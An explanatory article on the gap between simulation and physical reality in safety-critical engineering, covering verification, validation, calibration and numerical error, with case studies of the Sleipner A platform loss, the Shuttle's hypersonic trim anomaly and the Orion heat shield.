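# The simulation-to-reality gap in safety-critical engineering

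## What a simulation is, and what it means to verify or validate one

The simulation-to-reality gap is the difference between what a computer simulation predicts for some quantity and what the physical system does under the same conditions. It matters most in safety-critical engineering, the design of aircraft, reactors, vehicles and other machines whose failure can kill people. Engineers in these fields often use simulations to show that a design meets its safety requirements, but that result holds for the physical machine only as far as the simulation matches it.

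NASA's systems engineering handbook defines a model as a mathematical representation of reality and a simulation as the manipulation of a model. By that definition, working through a formula on paper is a simulation, and so is running a program that calculates the airflow around a wing across millions of small cells. Both raise the same questions about trust, but the formula is much easier to follow.

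### Why engineers simulate

*Verification and Validation in Computational Fluid Dynamics* (Oberkampf and Trucano, 2002), a review from the US weapons laboratory Sandia, attributes the growth of simulation-based design mainly to competition: makers of aircraft, cars and engines want to bring products to market sooner and more cheaply, and physical tests are slow and expensive. Testing every combination of ten speeds, ten road surfaces, ten states of tyre wear and ten loads would take 10,000 braking tests for a single car. The textbook chapter *Validation of Simulations* describes the usual compromise, in which engineers test at a few selected points, check the simulation there, and then rely on it between and beyond those points.

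Other tests would put people in danger or need conditions too rare to wait for. Some systems are impossible to test as a whole. Oberkampf and Trucano's examples are the catastrophic failure of a full-scale reactor containment building, a fire spreading through a high-rise, and a nuclear weapon in a road accident. In *Verification and Validation Benchmarks* (2007), they added the long-term underground storage of nuclear waste and remarked that it can be hard even to say what a "representative environment" would be for a complex system.

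A new design is in a similar position at first. Carson (2002), in *Model Verification and Validation*, points out that its model cannot be checked in a fully scientific way, because there is no real system yet to compare it with. So engineers often rely most on simulation when they have the least to check it against.

### A car that must stop within 40 metres

Take a car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a requirement that it stop within 40 m of the moment an obstacle appears. For the first half second, while the sensors and brakes respond, the car does not slow down, and it covers 10 m. Then the tyres hold it back with a force equal to the friction coefficient μ times the car's weight. Dividing by the mass gives a deceleration of μg, where g is 9.81 m/s², and a body that slows at that steady rate from speed v comes to rest after v²/(2μg). With t for the delay, the total is

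d = v·t + v²/(2μg)

On a dry road, with μ at 0.8, the stopping distance is 10 + 25.5 = 35.5 m, so the car stops 4.5 m short of the 40 m mark. On a slippery road, with μ at 0.4, the stopping distance is 10 + 51 = 61 m, and the car is still moving at nearly 13 m/s when it reaches the mark. The car needs a μ of at least about 0.68 to stop within 40 m.

The program evaluates this formula exactly both times. Nobody can tell from inspecting the program whether 35.5 or 61 is the true answer, because that depends on the road.

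Engineers call the stopping distance here the quantity of interest, meaning the output on which a decision depends. The term is needed because a simulation usually produces many outputs and may predict some much more accurately than others. A braking model that gets the distance right can still be badly wrong about the temperature of the brake discs.

### From the road to the number

Several steps lie between the physical car and the printed 35.5. The conference paper *Uncertainty and error in computational simulations* divides simulation into conceptual modelling, mathematical modelling, discretisation, programming and numerical solution, and something different can go wrong at each step.

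Conceptual modelling is the choice of what to include in a model. The example above treats the car as a single block on a level road, with no air resistance and no shift of weight onto the front wheels. Some of these simplifications are harmless, but a 5% downhill gradient adds about 1.7 m to the dry-road distance, which uses up more than a third of the margin.

The engineer then writes the physics as equations. Even if the physics is right, the equations can represent it badly, for example by holding friction constant when a real tyre's grip changes with speed. The equations also need numbers. ASME's *Introduction to VVUQ* (2025), a set of teaching slides from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers on verification, validation and uncertainty quantification, warns that input data are approximate and sometimes impossible to measure. For example, an engineer can't measure in advance the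 friction of a road that the car will meet next winter.

Few engineering equations have a simple exact solution like the one for d, so engineers discretise them, replacing smooth change with arithmetic over small steps of time or space. Suppose a program takes the car's speed at the start of each step, moves the car forward at that speed, and then lowers the speed. Steps of half a second give a dry-road stopping distance of 40.6 m, which is a fail. With the road and physics unchanged, steps of a tenth of a second give 36.5 m, and steps of a hundredth give 35.6 m.

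Mistakes can also enter when someone writes the program. A programmer who forgets the 2 in v²/(2μg) gets 61 m on the dry road, the same figure the correct program gives for the slippery one, so the number alone does not show which step went wrong. Running the program adds smaller errors, because computers round their numbers and many methods refine an estimate repeatedly and stop when it seems close enough.

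Errors can also cancel out and go unnoticed, as Oberkampf and Trucano warned in 2007. Suppose the friction on a test track is 0.67, but an engineer enters 0.8 and uses the half-second steps. The real car stops in about 40.4 m and the program prints 40.6 m. The results match closely only because two errors of about 5 m each act in opposite directions. Oberkampf and Trucano advised checking the arithmetic before looking at any experiment, so that a good match cannot bias the judgement.

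### Two meanings of "verification"

That check of the arithmetic is numerical verification, which means checking that a program solves its equations accurately, whether or not they are the right equations. Oberkampf and Trucano quote the engineer Patrick Roache: "Verification deals with mathematics; validation deals with physics." ASME divides verification into two jobs. Code verification looks for mistakes in the program by running it on a problem with a known solution. Solution verification estimates the error in the output someone wants to use, whose exact value is unknown, usually by repeating the run with finer steps and seeing how the result changes. The stepping program for the car would do well on both once its steps were small enough, and neither would require a test on a real road.

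Systems engineers, who manage the requirements of a whole project, use "verification" in a different sense. NASA's *Distinctions between Product Verification and Product Validation*, a section of the agency's handbook, defines it as proof that a product complies with each "shall" statement in its requirements. The proof may come from a test, an analysis, an inspection or a demonstration. NASA counts simulation as a form of analysis, generally for use when no prototype or finished product is available. An engineer can therefore verify "the car shall stop within 40 m" with a calculation. Showing by simulated runs that a design meets its stated requirements is most clearly called verification in simulation.

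The line "Stopping distance: verified" in a safety file can mean that the program solves the stopping equation accurately, that the simulated stops came in under 40 m, or that somebody braked a real car on a real road and measured the distance. If the simulation assumed a friction coefficient of 0.8, the first two claims remain true even when a real car on an icy road takes more than 40 m to stop. A reader can therefore mistake a simulated pass for a physical one even though nobody wrote anything false.

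Verification has long had competing definitions. In 1979, a committee of the Society for Computer Simulation recommended defining it in terms of how well a program matches the model behind it. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) later defined it as checking that the products of one phase of software development meet the requirements set in the previous phase. The American Nuclear Society and the International Organization for Standardization adopted essentially the same wording as the IEEE. Oberkampf and Trucano expected "long-term ambiguity and confusion" to follow.

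Murray-Smith (2009), in *Simulation Model Quality Issues in Product Engineering*, reports that engineers in some countries had swapped the meanings of "verification" and "validation", notably in missile modelling. He prefers the terms "internal verification" and "external validation". ASME, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, issued a standard for the vocabulary alone, *Verification, Validation, and Uncertainty Quantification Terminology in Computational Modeling and Simulation* (2022). Its 2025 teaching slides still note that these concepts are "distinctly different" from those of systems engineering. NASA uses "verification" in both senses. Its handbook applies the word to the spacecraft, while in its *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) verification means finding out how far a model complies with its own specification.

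### Validation, calibration and the range of conditions

Validation means comparing a model's predictions with physical measurements to judge whether the model is accurate enough for a stated use. For the car, engineers would measure the friction of a test track, brake from a known speed, and compare the measured stopping distance with the predicted one. The stated use is essential to the definition because an error of 2 m is tolerable when the margin is 4.5 m but too large when the margin is 1 m. Carson holds that no model is ever completely validated, and some critics doubt that validation is possible at all.

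Validating a model does not show that the car is safe. If the formula predicts a stopping distance of 61 m on the slippery road and the real car takes 61 m, the prediction is accurate but the car fails to meet the 40 m limit. Systems engineers also use the word "validation" differently. For NASA, validating a product means showing that it does its job in its intended environment, which for the car would include asking whether 40 m is a sensible limit.

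Calibration is the adjustment of a model's parameters until its output fits measurements. It is easy to confuse with validation because both end with a model that agrees with data. Suppose the true friction is 0.8 and the brakes take 0.75 s to respond, but the engineers still assume 0.5 s. The test car stops from 20 m/s in 40.5 m, and they lower the friction in the model to 0.67 so that its prediction matches. At 10 m/s, the adjusted model predicts 12.6 m, but the car needs 13.9 m. At 30 m/s, it predicts 83.6 m, but the car needs 79.8 m. The lower friction value compensates for the wrong delay only at 20 m/s.

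For this reason Murray-Smith insists that engineers never judge a model by the data they used to tune it. Oberkampf and Trucano are slightly more favorable to calibration, which they regard as a practical way to make predictions for conditions very close to those of existing experiments, provided that nobody presents it as a substitute for verification and validation.

How closely a model must match reality depends on two ranges of conditions. The validation domain is the range in which engineers have compared the model with physical measurements. The application domain, which ASME calls the intended use domain, is the range in which they use its predictions. ASME gives the example of a rush-hour traffic model, which needs data from rush hour rather than from a quiet Sunday morning. For the car, the validation domain might be dry asphalt at 10 to 25 m/s, while the application domain also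 includes motorways, rain and ice. NASA defines the validation domain more narrowly, as only the conditions in which the model agreed well with the measurements. Under either definition, the formula still gives a result outside the validation domain, and nothing in the output shows that the conditions were outside it.

### Four sources of mismatch

Numerical error is the difference between the computed answer and the exact solution of the model's equations. In the car example, the half-second steps caused an error of 5 m. Parameter uncertainty is incomplete knowledge of the numbers fed into the model. It is by far the largest source of error in the car example, where changing the friction from 0.8 to 0.4 changes the prediction by more than 25 m. Missing physics, also called model-form error, is the error that remains when the equations are solved exactly with the right parameters. It would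 arise if the tyres' grip fell with speed and the model left that out.

ASME's *Introduction to VVUQ* (2026) shows how to tell these apart with a teaching example in which a ball leaves a launcher at 50 m/s and an angle of 45 degrees. Ten launches average 80.3 m, while the model's average is 86.6 m, a little over 6 m too far. The time steps account for an uncertainty of about 2.8 m, and the inputs, chiefly a drag coefficient known only to within 10%, for about 5.9 m. The overshoot is no bigger than the two combined, so it can't yet be attributed to wind or the ball's spin, which the equations leave out. ASME advises shrinking the time steps and determining the drag coefficient more precisely before looking at the overshoot again.

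The remaining source is omitted parts, meaning components and conditions that never entered the simulation. Many classifications group these with missing physics, as ASME does with the wind, but the remedy is different. If the car tows an unbraked trailer of half its mass, the dry-road stop grows from 35.5 m to about 48 m, even though the friction law and the value of 0.8 are still correct. Finer steps, better tyre equations and more careful friction measurements would leave the prediction at 35.5 m until somebody thinks of the trailer or tests a car that is towing one.

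## Numerical error: solving the equations inaccurately

Engineers can look for numerical error without measuring anything physical. For the car, comparing the result with the exact formula revealed the 5 m error. Most structures have no such formula, so the error can stay hidden until something breaks, as it did with the base of a North Sea gas platform in 1991.

### Dividing a structure into elements

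Engineers usually use the finite element method to calculate stresses in a structure whose shape is too complicated for a formula. They divide the structure into a mesh of small blocks, called elements, which meet at shared points called nodes. The program assumes that movement under load varies in a simple way between nodes, such as a straight-line change from one node to the next. It finds the node movements at which the forces on every node balance, then uses them to calculate the strain in the material and, from that, the stress.

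The forces balance at the nodes, but the stresses inside the elements only approximate the true stresses. The simplest elements give a single stress value, calculated at the middle of the element, which represents the element poorly if the stress varies a lot across it.

Shear force tends to slide one slice of a wall past the next. In a concrete wall 5 m long, held at both ends with water pressing evenly on one side, the shear is zero halfway along and grows steadily to its maximum at the ends. If one element covers each half of the wall, the shear at the element's middle, 1.25 m from the end, is only half the maximum. With four equal elements, the outermost one gives 75% of the maximum, and with eight it gives 87.5%.

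Engineers can estimate the shear force at the end of the wall by extrapolating from the middles of the elements. In *The Sleipner Incident* (2016), a worked problem from NAFEMS, an association of engineering analysts, this gives exactly the right shear force for such a wall as long as the elements are rectangular. With skewed elements, the shear force at the middle of the element was off by 48%, and using that value for the end of the wall gave an error of 62%. Sharp inside corners, such as the one where a wall meets its support, also cause errors. Elastic theory, which assumes that a material deforms in proportion to the load and springs back afterwards, gives an infinite stress at a perfectly sharp corner, which makes the values in the elements around it inaccurate.

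### The loss of Sleipner A

On 23 August 1991 Norwegian Contractors, which built concrete platforms for North Sea oil and gas fields, was lowering the base of the Sleipner A platform into a fjord near Stavanger to prepare for attaching the deck. The base was 110 m high and consisted of 24 hollow concrete cells, four of which continued upwards as shafts. With about 5 m still to go, the crew heard a loud bang from one of the shafts, and water began to pour in at almost 1,000 tonnes a minute, far more than the pumps could handle. All 22 people on board escaped unhurt. The base sank within 18 minutes and imploded on the way down. The total loss was about $700 million.

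*Failure of an Offshore Platform* (Collins, Vecchio and colleagues, 2000) describes the part that broke. The base had 32 small triangular gaps, called tricells, between its cells. They were open at the top and filled with water as the base went down, so the walls between a tricell and an empty shaft had to hold back the full pressure of the sea. The designers could not make these walls very thick because the base had to float.

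Statoil, the Norwegian state oil company in charge of the field, considered 24 other possible causes before it blamed the tricell walls. The designers' mesh divided the structure into 23,000 elements. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *Statoil Cites Design Errors in Sleipner Structure Loss* (1991), the calculated shear forces in the area that failed were 47% too low, though other accounts say 43% or 45%. The design software checked several thousand places on the structure under several hundred loads and picked out the critical ones for engineers to check by hand. Because the calculated shear was so low, it didn't pick out the ends of the tricell walls.

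The low figure also explains most of the steel missing from the wall. Stirrups are steel bars that run through the thickness of a wall and help it resist shear. In the tricell walls, they stopped just below the point of failure. Engineers at the design firm later recalled a proposal to put a minimum amount of steel at every level, regardless of the analysis. Their colleagues had rejected it, partly because steel added weight and cost, and partly because they trusted the computer results.

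The wall failed at a head of about 65 m, the pressure under 65 m of water. It should have held 70 m, and 105 m with the usual safety factor of 1.5. After the accident, Collins and Vecchio analysed the wall as built, using a finite element program that modelled the cracking of reinforced concrete more realistically. The first run predicted failure at 62 m.

The second cause was the detailing of the reinforcement, meaning where each bar goes and how long it is. The steel bar with end plates that crossed each tricell corner was about 1 m long. Collins and colleagues found that making these bars half a metre longer, or carrying the stirrups further up, would have let the wall resist about 20 m more water. Either change would probably have saved the platform that day, though neither would have let the wall resist 105 m. Statoil concluded that the design would have been wrong even with correct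 forces, because the joint needed its own detailed analysis and never got one.

*The Sleipner sinking and Draugen*, a history of another platform that Norwegian Contractors was building at the time, reports that the company tested eight full-scale sections and that the results confirmed its engineers' explanation of the sinking. The Draugen base had the same error. Shell, which had ordered it, halted work for about three months until independent analyses matched the test results.

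### How the mesh got past its checkers

Wackers interviewed the engineers for *Resonating Cultures* (2004) and disputes that they made an error. After thinning the walls to save weight, they found that the tricell walls were too long for their thickness. They filled in the sharp corners with a triangular element, which shortened the walls and cut the number of elements in each wall from six to four. Some of the remaining elements were skewed by 13 and 26 degrees. The team's handbook accepted skew of up to 45 degrees, and a similar mesh had passed review on an earlier platform. When an outside verifier raised concerns about irregular elements, two consultants checked them all and left those in the tricells unchanged.

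Wackers is right that nobody broke a rule, but the rule concerned the shape of the elements and gave no estimate of the error in a particular answer. To estimate that error, the engineers would have had to repeat the calculation with a finer mesh.

### Refining the mesh

Suppose a program calculates a stress of 85 on a coarse mesh. The engineer halves the size of every element and gets 97, then halves it again and gets 100. The changes are 12 and 3, so each is a quarter of the one before. A method whose error falls by a factor of four when the elements halve has an order of accuracy of 2, because 4 is 2². (The stepping program for the car had an order of 1: steps a fifth as long gave an error a fifth as large.) With f₁, f₂ and f₃ for the results from the finest to the coarsest mesh, and r for the refinement factor, the observed order is

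p = ln[(f₂ − f₃)/(f₁ − f₂)] / ln r = ln(12/3) / ln 2 = 2

If the pattern continues, the next changes will be 3/4, then 3/16 and so on, and they add up to 1. The estimate for infinitely small elements is therefore

f₀ = f₁ + (f₁ − f₂)/(rᵖ − 1) = 100 + 3/3 = 101

This method, Richardson extrapolation, estimates the errors of the three meshes at 16, 4 and 1, so stopping at the coarsest mesh would have given a result about 16% too low.

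In real cases, the observed order of accuracy can differ from the theoretical one. The NPARC Alliance's *Examining Spatial (Grid) Convergence*, a tutorial on airflow simulation, uses three grids for an aircraft engine inlet and finds an observed order of 1.79, compared with a theoretical order of 2. The tutorial also uses a grid convergence index, which expresses the extrapolated error as a percentage and multiplies it by a safety factor of 1.25 for three grids or 3 for two. For the stress above, the index would be 1.25% of the finest grid's result.

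Checking a result by refining the mesh takes a lot of computing. Halving the element size in all three directions multiplies the number of elements by eight, so two refinements of the Sleipner mesh would have taken it from 23,000 elements to about 1.5 million. NAFEMS attributes the coarse mesh to the computers of the time and notes that engineers normally build a separate, finer model of the region of concern.

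Extrapolation works only once the results have settled into a regular pattern, which may not happen near a sharp corner or edge. *Certificate-Based Verification of Pulsed Field Ablation Models* (Dovelos, 2026) studied a heart treatment in which an electric field kills tissue around an electrode. On evenly spaced grids, the last refinement changed the answer at the electrode's edge about five times as much as the one before. The standard formula still produced a narrow error band, which did not contain the true value. A careful engineer would have seen that the changes were growing and discarded the band.

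Refinement also cannot show that a program is solving the right equations. Dovelos deliberately swapped the electrical conductivities of blood and heart muscle in one program and repeated the study. The results converged smoothly to 136.8 ohms, but the correct answer was 93.95 ohms.

### Manufactured solutions

Code verification needs a problem with a known answer, but few problems with complicated equations have one. In the method of manufactured solutions, the engineer invents an answer, puts it into the equations to find the load that would produce it, and runs the program with that load. The difference between the program's answer and the invented one should shrink at the expected rate as the mesh gets finer.

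The deflection u of a stretched string of length 1, fixed at both ends, obeys u″ = −q, where q is the load. To test a program that solves this equation, we can choose the solution u = sin(πx) and differentiate it twice to find the corresponding load, q = π² sin(πx), which need not be realistic. The exact deflection at the middle is 1. A simple program that divides the string into two, four and eight pieces gives 1.234, 1.053 and 1.013 there. The error falls by roughly a factor of four each time, as expected for a second-order method. If a programmer had accidentally made the load 2% too large, the results would converge just as smoothly to 1.02. An ordinary mesh study would not detect this mistake, but comparing the results with the exact solution would.

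Roy (2004), in *Review of Code and Solution Verification Procedures for Computational Simulation*, recommends this test because a mistake that leaves the results looking plausible often still slows their convergence. As an example, Roy applied it to two airflow programs on five grids, from 9 by 9 to 129 by 129 points, and both showed the expected order of 2. The test finds only mistakes that affect the answer, and Roy noted that problems with abrupt jumps, such as shock waves, were still an open research question in 2004.

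Manufactured solutions also show that stress is harder to calculate accurately than movement. *A Jacobian-free Newton-Krylov method for cell-centred finite volume solid mechanics* (2025) tests a related method on a solid cube. Halving the cell size divided the error in movement by about four, the average error in stress by a little under three, and the largest error in stress by about two. So a mesh that accurately predicts how far a wall bends may still be too coarse to predict the stress that breaks it.

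This kind of test would probably not have saved Sleipner A. The investigators blamed the mesh and the design decisions that followed from it, and none reported a mistake in the program's code.

### Adding up the load by hand

The shear force at the end of a tricell wall can be calculated without a finite element program. Under 65 m of seawater, the pressure is about 650 kN per square metre. NAFEMS simplifies the wall to a length of 5 m, so a strip 1 m high carries about 3,250 kN. The load is even and the two ends are alike, so each end carries half, about 1,600 kN. A computer result 47% too low would have been about 860 kN.

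This is an independent check because it uses only symmetry and the balance of forces. It does not depend on the mesh or the stiffness of the concrete. The bending of the wall does depend on stiffness, and the hand calculation gives only a safe upper limit for it. NAFEMS still considers the hand results good enough for designing the tricell. It also found that adding up the forces at the nodes, instead of using the stresses inside the elements, gave the exact shear force on every mesh, even the coarsest, so the designers could probably have got the right figure from the analysis they had already run.

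A professor in Trondheim told Wackers that any second-year student with a slide rule would have seen the mistake. Wackers replies that it was easy to see only after the platform had sunk. That is a fair point about most of the structure, since there were thousands of places to check, but less so about the tricells. Tricell corners had cracked during the construction of an earlier platform, Statfjord A, in the 1970s, and Norwegian Contractors had treated them as a weak point ever since.

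The engineers went back to the hand methods of twenty years earlier to design the replacement base. They had finished the design, and builders had completed most of the base, before the new computer results were ready. The base received its deck in April 1993.

Few projects can do everything by hand, and engineers increasingly run simulations in automated batches without an expert looking at each result. Dovelos proposes a small separate program that checks every answer against a written statement of the physics and calculates guaranteed limits on the numerical error. For the program with swapped conductivities, the limits were 88.6 and 220.9 ohms, much too far apart to support its answer of 136.8 ohms. The checking program would not catch a mistake in the written statement itself.

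### What a physical test could add

Elastic theory was adequate for finding the shear force in the tricell walls, since an accurate solution gives the same force as the hand calculation. A finer model of the tricell, the forces at the nodes or a hand calculation could therefore have revealed the 47% underestimate before anyone poured concrete, without a test on a real wall.

The designers took the wall's shear strength from the Norwegian concrete code of 1977. Collins and colleagues report that the code's formula predicted failure at a head of 120 m. That is above the required 105 m, so the wall would probably have passed without stirrups even if the designers had used the correct force. The formula greatly overestimated how much compression along the wall strengthens it against shear, and neither checking the arithmetic nor using a finer mesh could have revealed that. The later analysis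 came within 3 m of the real failure because the Toronto researchers had based their model of concrete on years of physical tests.

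## Missing physics, in equations and in test facilities

The Norwegian concrete code overestimated the shear strength of the tricell walls because its formula misrepresented how compression strengthens concrete against shear. This was a model-form error, meaning that the equation itself got the physics wrong. Test facilities can also misrepresent the physics. A wind tunnel that blows fairly cool air over a model spacecraft leaves out effects that occur only in very hot air, however carefully the staff run it. NASA met this problem on the Space Shuttle's first re-entry in 1981, and a different kind of ground test misled the agency before the Orion capsule flew around the Moon in 2022.

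### Why finer steps do not help

Let f_h be the number a program prints when it uses steps of size h, f the exact solution of its equations, and y what the physical system does. Then

f_h − y = (f_h − f) + (f − y)

The first bracket is the numerical error, which shrinks as the step size h decreases. The second bracket does not contain h, so refinement does not change it. If the parameters are right, the second bracket is entirely model-form error.

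Suppose the friction coefficient of the car's tyres is 0.8 at very low speed and falls by 0.01 for every metre per second, to 0.6 at 20 m/s. The braking distance is then the integral of v/(μ(v)g) from 0 to 20 m/s, which is 30.7 m. With the 10 m covered during the delay, the real car needs 40.7 m and exceeds its 40 m limit. The stepping program, which holds friction at 0.8, gave 40.6 m with its coarsest steps and 35.6 m with its finest. The coarsest result is almost right by luck. Smaller steps make the result less accurate because they bring it closer to the exact solution of an equation that leaves out the loss of friction with speed.

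Calibrating the friction at 20 m/s would help only at that speed, as it did when the brake delay was wrong. Statistical methods can estimate the second bracket, but only from measurements made in conditions close enough to the ones that matter.

### Similarity

Engineers who cannot test the full-size object often test a small copy. The copy can stand in for the original only if certain ratios are the same for both. For air flowing around a car, the most important is the Reynolds number,

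Re = ρVL/η

where ρ is the density of the air, V its speed, L the length of the car and η the viscosity, or stickiness, of the air. It compares the air's tendency to keep moving with the friction inside it. When two objects have the same shape and all the governing ratios agree, the flow around them has the same pattern, and engineers can convert forces measured on the small one into forces on the large one.

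Matching one ratio often makes another wrong. A quarter-scale model of a car travelling at 30 m/s needs a wind of 120 m/s to keep the same Reynolds number in ordinary air, which is achievable. A tenth-scale model needs 300 m/s, which is close to the speed of sound. The Mach number, which is the speed divided by the speed of sound, is then wrong, and the air compresses around the model as it would not around the car. Operators can avoid this by raising the air's density instead of its speed, if their tunnel can hold the pressure.

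A ship model cannot match both the waves and the friction of the full-size ship, and pressurizing the test facility does not solve this. The waves depend on V²/(gL), where V is speed, g is gravitational acceleration and L is hull length, so a model at 1/25 scale should move at a fifth of the ship's speed. Friction depends on the Reynolds number, so in the same water the model should move at 25 times the ship's speed. Naval engineers match the waves and calculate the friction separately with a formula, so part of the resistance reported for the ship is calculated rather than measured.

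Spacecraft returning from orbit are even harder to test. Wind tunnels usually reach high Mach numbers by using cold gas, in which sound travels slowly, so the gas need not move very fast. The Mach 10 air tunnel at NASA's Langley Research Center in Virginia heats its air to about 730 °C before expanding it, which gives a speed of roughly 1.4 km/s. The Shuttle at Mach 24 moved at nearly 7 km/s, so each kilogram of air that met it brought about 25 times as much energy as a kilogram of air in the tunnel.

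At that energy, air molecules vibrate strongly, and then many of them break apart into atoms, a process called dissociation. Vibration and dissociation both absorb energy that would otherwise raise the temperature. This lowers the ratio of specific heats, γ, which is the heat needed to warm a gas by one degree at constant pressure divided by the heat needed at constant volume. γ is 1.4 in cool air and lower in hot, dissociated air.

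A change in γ has a large effect on the flow. A strong shock wave, such as the one in front of a returning spacecraft, compresses a gas by a factor of up to (γ + 1)/(γ − 1), which is 6 for a γ of 1.4 and about 15 for a γ of 1.14. The formula is only a guide for the real flow, in which γ falls in stages behind the shock.

### The Shuttle's first entry

The Shuttle carried two astronauts on its first orbital flight, so its designers had to rely on ground tests and calculation for the high-speed return. They compiled many hours of wind-tunnel results in a data book. *Experimental and Computational Analysis of Shuttle Orbiter Hypersonic Trim Anomaly* (Brauckmann, Paulson and Weilmuenster, 1995) describes how an advisory group turned these data into a best estimate for flight. The group scaled the results by Reynolds number below Mach 15 and by a viscous-interaction parameter, which combines the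 Mach and Reynolds numbers, above it. Neither parameter accounts for γ, the ratio of specific heats.

The group had considered the effects of hot air, which engineers call real-gas effects. It judged the data on them too uncertain to justify changing the estimates, so it widened the tolerances, the error that designers allowed for in the prediction. This was a sensible way to treat a known gap in the evidence, but the central prediction was still for a vehicle flying through an ideal gas.

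During the high, fast part of the entry, the nose tended to pitch up more than predicted in the data book, a difference of about 0.03 in the pitching-moment coefficient. This coefficient is the air's turning effect divided by the dynamic pressure (half the air's density times the speed squared), the wing area and the wing's average chord, or front-to-back width. With a chord of about 12 m, the error was equivalent to the dynamic pressure on the whole wing area, some 250 m², acting 36 cm from the point of balance. To hold the vehicle steady, the control system lowered the body flap, a hinged panel at the tail, to about 16 degrees, twice the expected angle.

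Engineers proposed three explanations over the following years. Mach number might change the flow more than they had assumed, friction in the thin air at high altitude might make the flap less effective, or the chemistry of hot air might be responsible. Brauckmann and colleagues tested small steel models, up to 25 cm long, in five tunnels at Langley and compared the results with computer solutions for tunnel and flight conditions.

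| Setting | Mach number | γ around the vehicle | Pitching moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Shuttle entry | about 24 | about 1.14 (computed) | 0.03 more nose-up than predicted |
| Air tunnels | 6 and 10 | 1.4 | fairly close to flight at those Mach numbers |
| Helium tunnel | about 20 | 1.67 | clearly more nose-down than flight |
| Heavy-gas tunnel | 6 | about 1.15 | 0.027 to 0.029 more nose-up than in air |

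The helium tunnel came close to the flight values of both the Mach and Reynolds numbers. Its results still pitched the nose too far down, as the preflight prediction had, because helium's γ is even further from the flight value than cool air's is. The heavy-gas tunnel used tetrafluoromethane (CF₄), which is chemically unlike air. It ran at a quarter of the flight Mach number but reproduced almost the whole shift, because the γ of CF₄ in the tunnel was close to the flight value.

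The Shuttle's belly curves away over roughly the last fifth of its length, and the air expands as it passes. The computation showed that with a low γ the air expands further, which lowers the pressure under the tail and raises the nose. The researchers also ran the calculation at Mach 24 with γ held at 1.4. Pressures under the tail changed only a little from those at Mach 10, which ruled out Mach number as the main cause. That run is also a clear example of model-form error, since a finer mesh would have solved the equations more accurately without correcting the value of γ.

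With the flap at about 16 degrees, the calculation with chemistry gave a shift of 0.028. *Navier-Stokes simulations of Orbiter aerodynamic characteristics including pitch trim and bodyflap* (Weilmuenster, Gnoffo and Greene, 1994) had already reported flap angles within 10% of flight values and aerodynamic forces and moments within 5%.

The agreement is good but incomplete, and everyone involved knew the flight result beforehand. With the flap undeflected, the computation gave a shift of 0.040 and the heavy-gas tunnel gave 0.029. In the computation, the flap was more effective in flight than in the tunnel, but an analysis of the early flights had concluded that the data book's figure for the flap was correct. Brauckmann and colleagues did not resolve this disagreement.

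European facilities provided a further check using air itself. *Extrapolation from Wind Tunnel to Flight*, by Muylaert, Walpot and colleagues, describes two, in France and Germany, that could give air enough energy to break up its oxygen molecules. The German one could also break up the nitrogen molecules. Comparing the French results with those from a conventional Mach 10 tunnel again pointed to real-gas effects, and tests in both high-energy facilities showed lower pressure under the rear of the model.

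### Orion's heat shield

Orion's heat shield is 5 m across and made of 186 blocks of a material called Avcoat. On the way back from the Moon, the capsule is exposed to temperatures of about 2,760 °C. The Avcoat chars and slowly wears away, which carries off heat. As it decomposes, it releases gas that has to escape through the charred layer.

NASA flew an uncrewed Orion capsule around the Moon in late 2022 on the Artemis I mission. The capsule returned by a skip entry, dipping into the atmosphere and rising out again before its final descent. Its heat shield did not behave as tests had predicted. Engineers later found more than 100 places where charred material had broken off, leaving some cavities more than an inch deep. The cabin had stayed at a comfortable temperature, and a crew would have been safe.

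The tests before the flight included the skip, but NASA explained in December 2024 that they used much higher heating rates than the capsule met in flight. The strong heating in the tests quickly formed a porous char, which let the gas escape. In flight, the heating eased between the two dips. Char formed more slowly, while heat already stored in the shield kept producing gas inside it. The Avcoat was not permeable enough to let the gas out, so the pressure rose until the material cracked.

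Here the harsher test, which engineers often treat as the cautious choice, hid the problem. A toy calculation shows how this can happen. If gas forms at a rate G and leaks out at a rate k times the pressure, the pressure levels off at G/k. Suppose the harsh test gives a G of 3 and, because its char is porous, a k of 3, so the pressure settles at 1. Milder heating might give a G of 1 but a k of only 0.2, and the pressure then climbs to 5. Tripling the heat load tests whether the shield fails from too much heat, but it reveals very little about a failure that depends on how fast gas forms relative to how fast it escapes.

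The investigators ran 121 thermal tests in eight series. They reproduced the flight's heating in an arc jet, which blows electrically heated gas at a sample and had been improved to follow the measured conditions more closely. This time the Avcoat cracked. They also cut about 200 samples from the flown shield. A few areas had been permeable from the start, and those had neither cracked nor lost char. This is strong evidence for the explanation because the permeable and impermeable areas went through the same entry. An independent review team led by Paul Hill, a former Shuttle flight director, agreed with the cause.

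The same flight exposed an error in a computer model. *NASA's Readiness for the Artemis II Crewed Mission to Lunar Orbit* (2024), a report by NASA's inspector general, describes unexpected melting and erosion in the bolts that join the capsule to its service module, which opened a gap and let in more heat. Three of the four bolts had this damage, according to SpaceNews, and post-flight analysis attributed it to a discrepancy in the thermal model. For the next flight, NASA modified the bolts slightly and added insulating material to the gaps.

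### Flying the same shield again

For Artemis II, the first flight with a crew, NASA kept the less permeable shield and changed the entry. The capsule would come in more steeply and spend less time in the conditions that had caused gas to build up. This cut the distance it could fly after reaching the atmosphere from 4,800 to 1,775 nautical miles, which made it harder to avoid bad weather at the landing site.

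Charles Camarda, a former astronaut who researched heat shields at NASA, objected publicly before the flight. He argued that the agency did not understand well enough how cracks start and spread in Avcoat to put a crew behind the same shield. The objection was serious because reproducing a known failure in an arc jet is easier than predicting what happens on a path no Orion has flown. National Geographic's *Artemis II's last test* points out that NASA did not send another capsule through a real re-entry first.

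NASA replied that it had identified the relevant condition and could predict what would happen if it changed the material or the entry. Hill, whose team had examined the evidence for three months, called the agency's work "eye-watering" in *After critics decry Orion heat shield decision*. *Is Orion's heat shield really safe?* (Berger, 2026) reported that Jared Isaacman, NASA's new administrator, spent half a day in January 2026 reviewing the findings with outside experts and then declared "full confidence" in the shield. Camarda remained opposed.

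Artemis II splashed down on 10 April 2026 with its four astronauts safe. After the first inspections, NASA (2026) reported that the heat shield had lost far less char than on Artemis I, and that its condition agreed with the arc-jet tests done since that flight. Hill told NASA's safety advisory panel that the shield had lost char in about nine places, compared with more than 100 on Artemis I (Ars Technica, *It turns out that Orion's much-maligned heat shield performed really well*, 2026). In October, NASA (2026) announced that further analysis had confirmed the early findings.

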